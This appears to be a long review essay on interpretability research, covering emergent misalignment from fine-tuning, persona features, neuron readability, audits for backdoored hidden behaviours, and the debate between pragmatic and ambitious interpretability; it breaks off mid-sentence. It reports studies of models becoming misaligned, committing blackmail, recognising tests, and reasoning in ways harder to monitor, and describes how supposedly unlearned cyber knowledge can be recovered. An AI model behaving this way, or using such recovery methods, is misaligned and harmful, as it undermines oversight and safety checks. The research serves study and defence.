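The basic behaviour replicates, but its strength varies widely. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, while training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. Medical advice is a less demanding test because the questions they used to evaluate the models also concern safety and harm. A small model might also fail to recognise a security flaw as a sign of bad intent, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

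Misalignment tended to increase more in larger models, with a correlation between size and increase of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. For code, the trend depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion parameters, so it may reflect a size threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, though not statistically significantly so. GPT-OSS-20B was slightly more aligned after training on insecure code than on secure code. Models that started out better aligned also tended to deteriorate more, regardless of size.

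Newer models may be more resistant to becoming misaligned through fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models and measured how much more misaligned each became. The two most recent, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. Two older Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, both scored about 0.22, so size made no clear difference between them. Release date did not consistently predict how the other models ranked. Architectural differences also complicate such comparisons, because the same fine-tuning method can leave much of one model unchanged while altering the corresponding parts of another.

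Giving an educational reason for the insecure code largely prevented misalignment in GPT-4o, but not in Qwen 2.5 14B. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on insecure code without a reason, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when trained with the educational reason. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code came without a reason. This weakens the argument that models generalise from the intention that the training data implies, at least for a model of this size.

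A proposed internal warning sign of misalignment was also unreliable. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model by training a small added component, and found that the direction in which this component was changing turned sharply at about the time the model became misaligned. When Rao and colleagues alternated between training on bad and good advice, they saw a sharp turn only in the first phase, and across training such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

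The evidence for persona features has held up better. Vetter and colleagues found features with similar effects in four open models, though the most effective feature differed between models. This supports the general claim that character features contribute to misalignment, but does not show that every model has a counterpart of latent #10. The internal evidence in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* comes from only one model.

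### Why do some findings transfer better than others?

Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web text, and nearly all of the models use some version of the transformer. Both should make their representations similar. Scale may increase similarity up to a point, since the agreement that Murphy and Brostow measured rose until models had about one billion parameters and then levelled off. Training on the same model's answers can also make models alike. DeepSeek trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same opening sentences of reasoning led to broadly similar refusal decisions in both.

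Safety training varies more between developers than pretraining does, which suggests that findings about what models learn from text should transfer more widely than findings about how chat training uses it. The evidence mostly fits this prediction. Chat training preserves truthfulness directions but not refusal directions. OLMo-3 and Llama both represent broad moral content, but refusal seems to depend on much of it only in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a direction for questions that a model cannot answer correctly, which depends on each model's gaps in knowledge. Converted vectors for this direction kept 30% to 79% of their effect, a lower range than for truthfulness and sentiment.

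Differences in safety training may explain why refusal depends on different knowledge in different models, but the studies have not established this because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. Researchers could test it by giving copies of one base model different kinds of safety training and repeating the swaps on each. If refusal then depended on different knowledge in each copy, the safety training would have to be the cause.

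### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot check most claims about the internals of closed models. They have no access to the activations behind the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the awareness vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or latent #10 in GPT-4o. They can sometimes check claims about behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's public service and confirmed that this made it more misaligned on all six of their tests. But they could not obtain versions from partway through training, so they could not test whether stopping early would have prevented the problem, as it often did in open models.

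Similar results in open models make a claim about a closed model more plausible, but they cannot confirm it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 are similar in size and broad design, yet refusal seems to depend on different knowledge in each. A researcher who had studied only one of them would have had no reason to expect the difference.

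## Which general ideas came from applied work?

Most of the general ideas that applied researchers use came from people who wanted to understand how networks represent things, not to fix a particular fault. Applied researchers have tested these ideas on real failures and sometimes shown their limits. They have also produced a few general claims of their own, mainly about what fine-tuning does to a model.

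### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is older than chatbots. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained networks to predict words from their context, which gave each word a vector. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was close to the vector for "queen". Going from "man" to "king" therefore meant moving in roughly the same direction, and by roughly the same distance, as going from "woman" to "queen".

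Researchers find a refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction, using averages over prompts instead of single words. The refusal study extended the idea by showing that a direction can control how a model responds to a request as well as what a word means.

The idea of superposition began as an explanation for why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it.

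Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three concepts. It can represent them as three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the directions for whichever concepts are present, and a later layer can test for each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction.

| Concepts present | Activation | Dot product with 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
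|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative values, it gets the first two cases right and fails completely on the third. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, but each neuron is hard to interpret by itself. The first, for example, rises with concept 1 and falls with either of the others. Researchers found that tiny networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when the concepts are rare enough.

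If language models did the same, it made sense to look for the hidden directions instead of studying neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer model and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret. They worried that the method would not scale to leading models and so could not contribute to safety in practice, but eight months later Anthropic (2024) reported that it did scale.

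Safety was therefore one reason for developing SAEs, but the research did not start from a particular failure. The applied uses came later, when OpenAI used an SAE to find the toxic persona latent and Anthropic used SAE features to study Claude's awareness of being tested.

### Entity recognition and the global workspace

The idea of entity recognition came from a partly applied study. In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues wanted to know why models make up facts about unfamiliar people and things. They gave Gemma 2 models the names of athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names into known and unknown by whether the model could correctly answer questions about them. Then they searched for SAE latents that were active only on known names or only on unknown ones.

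A latent had to work for all four kinds of name, so each one was ranked by its worst result. A latent that is active on 90% of known athletes and no unknown ones, but separates known from unknown songs by only 10 percentage points, scores 10. One that separates every kind by 50 points scores 50 and ranks higher. This rules out a latent that only recognises famous athletes.

Steering with a latent for unknown names made the chat model decline questions it would normally answer, and steering with one for known names made it invent details about names it didn't know. The SAEs were trained on the base models, so chat training apparently made use of a distinction the base model already made. Later work found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result is not limited to one developer's models. The study was prompted by hallucination, but it mainly found that a model represents something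 about its own knowledge.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, started further from any practical problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Zhou and colleagues had read the middle layers of GPT-2-XL as if each were the last, but the J-lens allows for what later layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. For a given layer, the lens averages these tables over many tokens and uses the single table J that results:

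estimated final activation = J × (activation at this layer)

The researcher then converts the estimate into scores for words, as the model does after its last layer. For example, suppose raising one number in the activation by 1 raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in one text and by 4 in another. The average slope is 3, so a 5 in that position adds 15 to the score for "Paris".

Averaging is also a weakness of the lens. If a third text gives a slope of −30, the average becomes −8, and the lens would treat the same activation as evidence against "Paris". Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. The J++ lens was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

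Using the original lens, Anthropic's researchers found what they call a global workspace. Anthropic describes it as an emergent space in Claude that holds thoughts that do not appear in the output. The name comes from a cognitive science theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

As with a probe, reading a word from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. A stricter test would change the activation's content and look for several different effects. Suppose a model infers, without writing it, that a riddle is about a spider. If "spider" is in a shared workspace, replacing it with "ant" should change both the number of legs the model gives, from eight to six, and what it writes about webs.

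The lens itself works on models other than Claude. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's team released a demonstration on a Qwen model, and Murphy and Brostow used the same kind of calculation to compare 23 language models. But these results are only weak evidence that other models have a global workspace, because a lens can find similar words in two models that use them differently.

### Were neurons readable all along?

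SAEs became popular partly because interpreting individual neurons looked hopeless. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Cammarata, who started that project, now argues that the field gave up on neurons for the wrong reasons.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model in which they first studied circuits. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This suggests that an ordinary design problem had made the original neurons hard to interpret.

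Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures. The original example of superposition, a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, also looks weaker now. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

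For language models, we need to know what a neuron computes. In many current models, a neuron has three fixed vectors g, u and w. When it receives an activation x, it computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU is a function that stays near zero when its input is strongly negative, so g works as a gate that decides whether the neuron does anything. The number u · x can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the model either towards w or away from it. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and examines them separately.

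In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. Most apparent mixtures seemed to arise because a neuron's function expanded in steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

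Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Much of this depends on how weak an activation the researcher includes. A neuron that is strongly active on Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people related to him, so it has one job at a high threshold and several related ones at a lower threshold. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. We also can't compare the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, because neurons counted in the older figure needed an explanation that predicted how active they would be, while those in the newer one only had to have one main job.

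Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested prediction more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and gave the descriptions to another model. That model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though this was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The descriptions were also good enough for a harder test, which was to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

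Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's chosen experts, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a researcher can ignore most neurons at any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this more widely by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has many more neurons in total.

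Each neuron may be readable while the full explanation of a single token keeps getting longer. A researcher who can name thousands of active neurons still has to work out how they combine and which matter to the question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related objection about the texts used in such studies. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so its explanations should hold for jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The paper proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. Explanations based on readable neurons have not yet passed that test for complex behaviour.

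Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons that all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. On this view, directions are still the right way to study the residual stream, and SAEs trained on it may still be useful even if the original argument for them was partly wrong.

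### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view of neurons using a different method. Past researchers mostly labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap also used the J-lens to read what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it pushes the model towards "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers.

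Facts are still spread over many neurons. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes a test in which Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 facts. For 15 of them, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts. This helps explain why, after they intervened on the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. They suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, when the model fills a gap using the clues that remain. This explanation would complement entity recognition, which affects whether the model answers at all.

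### From neurons to safety tasks and back

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) took these general findings into applied research by testing whether neurons are useful without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

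Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Other researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger) or made them broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons whose functions the model had already learned in pretraining. The persona hypothesis predicts the same pattern for character, and here it appeared in single neurons and across a wider range of behaviours.

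If fine-tuning reuses familiar neurons, the neurons that change should reveal what a model has learned. 新智元 reports a test of this idea on 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, knew nothing about how each model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour correctly identified |
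|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The neurons therefore added 14 percentage points, and steering added the rest of the improvement. One model discussed Israeli food only when the prompt mentioned the year 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned it, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The percentages exclude the 10 clean models, so they don't measure false alarms.

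Developers had fine-tuned all 68 models with LoRA. Such limited training is likely to reuse what a model has already learned, while months of reinforcement learning might teach it more that is new. The audit therefore supports the general claim only for small amounts of fine-tuning.

### Hidden knowledge

Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning meant to delete dangerous knowledge. Developers usually check it with a test such as WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. If the model's accuracy falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, the knowledge seems to be gone.

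Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly available models that had been through unlearning. Instead of having each model choose a letter from A to D, they compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. A model that picks letters at random would fail the usual test, but it could still give the correct answer a probability of 0.04 and the other three 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

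The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, had in effect built a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. In models trained with four other methods, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and late layers then suppressed it. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with one method.

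In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place, but the restored neurons could have carried part of the answer with them. A second experiment avoids this problem. In models trained with two of the methods, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction can't supply a fact that a model has lost, so the models must still have had much of the knowledge.

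Researchers had suspected this for some time. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on other facts it was supposed to remove, which could not be worked out from the first ones. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* had also found, using artificial data, that three kinds of safety training, including unlearning, changed the MLP weights very little.

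*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses steering to provide separate evidence. The researchers made a model unlearn one set of facts and recorded how its activations changed at each layer. They then used those changes as steering vectors on a model that had unlearned a different set, and recovered part of what it had supposedly lost. They had calculated the vectors without using those facts, so the vectors can't have contained them. Vectors from English text also worked in other languages, particularly Chinese, and the pattern held for three unlearning methods. However, the researchers tuned the steering strength to recover as much as possible, so the results show the worst case for unlearning.

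The claim that unlearning often hides knowledge is one of the clearest general findings to come from a safety problem. It isn't universal, since 9 of the 23 models did not show the same pattern on most questions, and hiding knowledge can still protect against casual misuse. It also depended on ideas from elsewhere, as most of the applied findings do:

| Idea | What prompted it | Later work that used it |
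|---|---|---|
| Concepts as directions | Vectors for words | Refusal directions and persona vectors |
| Superposition | Neurons that respond to unrelated things | Sparse autoencoders |
| Sparse autoencoders | The search for units easier to read than neurons | Studies of misaligned personas and awareness of tests |
| Entity recognition | Invented facts about unfamiliar names | Research on when Claude declines to answer |
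| Jacobian lens | Interest in what models represent in their middle layers | Shone and Dunlap's readings of neurons |
| Readable neurons | Doubts about the evidence for superposition | Audits of fine-tuned models |
| Fine-tuning reuses existing functions | Backdoors and emergent misalignment | Audits for hidden behaviour |
| Unlearning often hides knowledge | Attempts to delete dangerous knowledge | Shone and Dunlap's search for how models hide it |

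## Can problem-driven research be expected to produce general knowledge?

Applied researchers have taken most of their general ideas from people who were curious about networks. Now that DeepMind and Anthropic have moved much of their effort to practical problems, work on those problems might start to produce general ideas of its own, or the field might stop getting new ones. Researchers argued about this publicly in December 2025. DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and four days later Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

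### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's researchers say they organise their work around concrete tasks because they had found it easy to fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation. They measured progress by how closely an SAE could reproduce activations using only a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what to conclude about the model from a slightly lower error. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls not learning much in the first half of 2024.

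The team learned more after it switched to proxy tasks, its term for objective tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. For example, the researchers had expected a probe built from a few interpretable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly it didn't. SAEs were good, however, at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for names that a model recognises. Nanda concludes that SAEs help when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model, but that steering vectors and probes work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

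The worry about self-deception has independent support. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance. If each of 10,000 places has a 0.1% chance of looking responsive by accident, about ten will. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

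Méloux and colleagues' remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives. Researchers can do all of that without working on a practical problem, for example while studying addition out of curiosity. So the danger of self-deception is a good reason to test explanations, but a weaker reason to choose what to explain based on safety problems.

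DeepMind's researchers partly accept this. In their essay, the "task" can be as modest as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, and they recommend that check even to people who only want scientific understanding. They also say researchers should not state the result purely in the field's own terms. For example, showing that an SAE latent affects the output and that its top examples seem to be about tests provides weak evidence, and it is better to show that steering with a vector made from prompts about tests makes a model commit blackmail more often.

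### Knowledge of methods and knowledge of models

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes between contributing a method, which means showing how best to solve a type of problem, and contributing understanding, which means explaining some phenomenon. A new method has to beat simpler ones, but an explanation only has to make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be right.

The essay then concedes that interpretability's contributions to safety are, in practice, mostly about method, because current models are so different from the future systems it is concerned with that most facts about current models won't be directly useful. Its authors think their own work on entity recognition, for example, mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it showed about why models make things up.

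The DeepMind researchers are betting that methods will outlast facts. If they are right, we should expect problem-driven research to produce mainly know-how. But they are also assuming that language models have something in common, so know-how and facts about models are hard to separate completely. Suppose a method for finding refusal directions keeps working in every new model for ten years. Something about how models represent refusal must then have stayed the same, and a researcher could try to find out what.

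### How far could understanding go?

A footnote in the essay describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. The researchers think interpretability's successes came from the legible part and that the field has made little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the messy part, or just limit the harm it could do, even if this leaves their understanding incomplete.

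Some invented numbers show what this would mean for prediction. Suppose a model refuses when a total is positive. How harmful the request looks adds 4 to the total in a clear case and 1 in a borderline case. A thousand small heuristics each add or subtract 0.05, more or less at random, so their sum typically has a size of about

0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6

A researcher who knows only the main influence will predict the clear case correctly more than 99% of the time but get the borderline case wrong about a quarter of the time. If an attacker finds a prompt on which all thousand heuristics subtract, together they contribute −50, and the main influence has little effect on the output.

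On this view, general knowledge of models is possible, but it would cover typical behaviour, much as knowledge of a climate covers typical weather, and would leave out many of the odd mistakes and attacks that applied researchers are asked to explain.

This picture of the tail may be too pessimistic. The essay also notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so some of what looks messy is structure that the tools missed. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the tail might even consist of readable pieces, and the difficulty would be their number. DeepMind's researchers say that their change of strategy doesn't depend on which view is right.

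### Would Newton have had a theory of change?

DeepMind's team chooses projects by asking how they would help advanced AI go well, and wants results within about ten years. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticized this kind of reasoning because he thinks it steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

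This is a strong argument against choosing research only by its foreseeable effects, but it doesn't show that people who start from a practical problem make fewer discoveries. It also relies on famous successes, and we rarely hear about people whose curiosity led nowhere.

Ngo later separated engineering approaches to making models safe from scientific ones. Two signs of a scientific approach are that it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it works, we will know so in advance. By this standard, ambitious interpretability attempts science, while pragmatic interpretability attempts engineering but may drift away from it. For example, a project to stop models behaving differently in tests could end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

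Rohin Shah, who the DeepMind researchers say influenced their views, replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work. He added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science, including much academic research. That seems right, and it weakens Ngo's contrast between engineering and science. The study of harm pressure in Claude looks incremental because it explained one odd failure on multiple-choice questions, yet it is among the best existing accounts of a mechanism. Another commenter took the middle view that even if no single breakthrough solves the problem, looking for principled approaches often generates more ideas than looking for the easiest partial fix.

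The essay concedes to Ngo that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration. It reports internal disagreement about how much of this work to do, but supports part of the field continuing with it. It argues that the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards pragmatism, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, though it admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is. David Bau, asked for an opinion on the essay at a workshop, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which compares the field's present upheaval to the one Venetian glassmakers went through in the seventeenth century.

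### The case for aiming at full understanding

Gao also argues for ambitious work on practical grounds. A programmer can look for a bug by adding statements that print a few values, running the program and guessing. Each run reveals little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full account of a model's mechanisms to help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

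Gao also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to outlast current models. Advanced AI will probably not resemble these models, so Gao thinks only deep facts about them will be worth much. DeepMind's researchers also expect future models to be different, but they conclude that facts about today's models won't be worth much.

Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, replacing the real activations with those predictions, and checking whether the model still performs well. They can make such tests stricter over time, but Gao sees a social obstacle. Stricter tests make results look less impressive, so nobody wants to publish such results unless the field starts to reward rigour.

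The long-term plan is to build up from small models. If researchers had a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, they might find patterns that recur in larger models and use them to interpret GPT-2. DeepMind's team is wary of this route because it thinks tiny models are so unlike leading ones that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

Readers of Gao's essay raised two difficulties. One argued that a model absorbs more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. The ambitious researcher then has to settle for answering particular questions more reliably than others can, which starts to sound like pragmatic research. Another, a mathematician, asked whether we might find a mechanistic explanation for each small region of a model's possible inputs but none that covers them all. Research on misalignment gives a hint of this,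 since a direction that controls misalignment after training on bad medical advice does not control it after training on insecure code. If that pattern is common, even complete success in many local cases would not produce a general theory.

### Do task scores select for control?

The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes an objection that neither Ngo nor Gao quite makes. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and under DeepMind's approach it competes with methods that need fewer and don't look inside the model. The interpretability work that survives is therefore whatever beat those methods on the task, which may not be the work that produced understanding.

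Suppose one team reduces a model's lies by 80% with a steering vector but doesn't know why it works. Another team finds out why the model lies and uses that knowledge to reduce its lies by 60%. If methods are judged only by how much they reduce lying, the next team will build on the steering vector. After many rounds like this, the field could be very good at controlling models and still know little about why they lie.

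DeepMind's leading example fits this worry. The example is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware that it was being tested. DeepMind's researchers describe this as using model internals without doing interpretability, because the aim was to control the model, not to understand it. They were pleased that partial understanding had been enough.

The objection has less force when the task is to make a prediction, because an explanation can then succeed by being correct. But designing a task that requires understanding is surprisingly hard. DeepMind's researchers regard finding a model's hidden goal as a test of whether we can understand what is happening inside the model. They admit in a footnote, though, that the teams in one such exercise had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

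*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay that responds to both visions, proposes training an AI assistant to predict things like the results of interventions on another model. The theory is that the assistant can't do this well without learning how that model is organised. In one such system, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can also read, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone.

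This could bring the two scores closer together, but the assistant might predict interventions extremely well while people learn little about the model beyond which concepts it relied on. The essay suggests also rewarding the assistant for how well a person performs with its help, perhaps using another language model in place of the person. That would measure more directly what people have learned, provided the substitute has trouble with the same things people do.

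### Exploring first and testing last

The work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either camp. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything, including features, probes and steering, until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. He and his colleagues take a similar attitude in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time.

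The researchers who found the Assistant axis began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They looked for a practical use, such as making models harder to jailbreak, only after they had stumbled on the axis. DeepMind's researchers, who give this account, accept that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for a task from the start.

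That admission fits poorly with their own advice. They recommend exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, with at most one extension, and then either finding a task that confirms the insight or moving on. Applied strictly, this rule could well have ended the Assistant project. They reply that other researchers should not expect the same results, because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is almost always something to find.

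A year later, Anthropic had moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey gives several reasons for favouring work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

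The team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from training, and it now describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on a complete list of parts. Practical and scientific aims may fit together best in this work. A developer who wants to know before training how a dataset will affect a model has no finished model to steer or repair, so only knowledge that carries over from other cases can help.

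### Pasteur's quadrant

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that research can pursue practical use and fundamental understanding together, rejecting the usual picture of a line running from pure to applied research. He classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether practical uses guide it. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding, Thomas Edison's inventions were guided only by use, and Louis Pasteur's work combined the two, which Stokes called use-inspired basic research. In the 1850s, for example, a manufacturer in Lille asked Pasteur why some batches of beet alcohol were spoiling, and Pasteur's research on fermentation helped establish that microbes cause both fermentation and disease.

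Some interpretability research fits this description. Developers needed to know whether unlearning had removed dangerous knowledge, and the answer turned out to be a fairly general fact about fine-tuning. The comparison with Pasteur is also less flattering to applied research in one respect, because both relied on existing ideas. Pasteur began studying fermentation with ideas from earlier work on crystals, which suggested that living things were involved. Applied researchers similarly began studying refusal with the idea that models represent concepts as directions.

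But practical problems didn't always lead to understanding in Pasteur's field either. Half a century earlier, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert had learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers, without knowing why the method worked. A developer can likewise fix a model with a steering vector without knowing why it works. Pasteur learned more because he continued his research after the manufacturer's problem, with experiments on milk, wine and sterile broth, whereas applied interpretability research often stops once the model behaves as intended.

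The analogy is weakest in the object of study. Yeast in Lille worked much like yeast anywhere else, and yeast still works that way today. Language models differ between developers, and companies replace them within months. Refusal seems to draw on different knowledge in OLMo-3 and Llama, even though the two models are similar in age and size. A researcher who fully explains one model's failure may therefore have learned something about that model's training but little about language models in general.

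Stokes's scheme also can't settle the disagreement between DeepMind and Gao, because it classifies them the same way. Both want to understand models and to make advanced AI safe. They disagree about how closely the intended use should guide each step of the research, which Stokes's two questions don't address.

### What record would favour each side?

It would be natural to settle the matter by counting results, but a count can mislead if breakthroughs are rare and very valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem-driven project has a 50% chance of producing a finding worth 2, and a curiosity-driven one has a 1% chance of producing a finding worth 200. The expected values are

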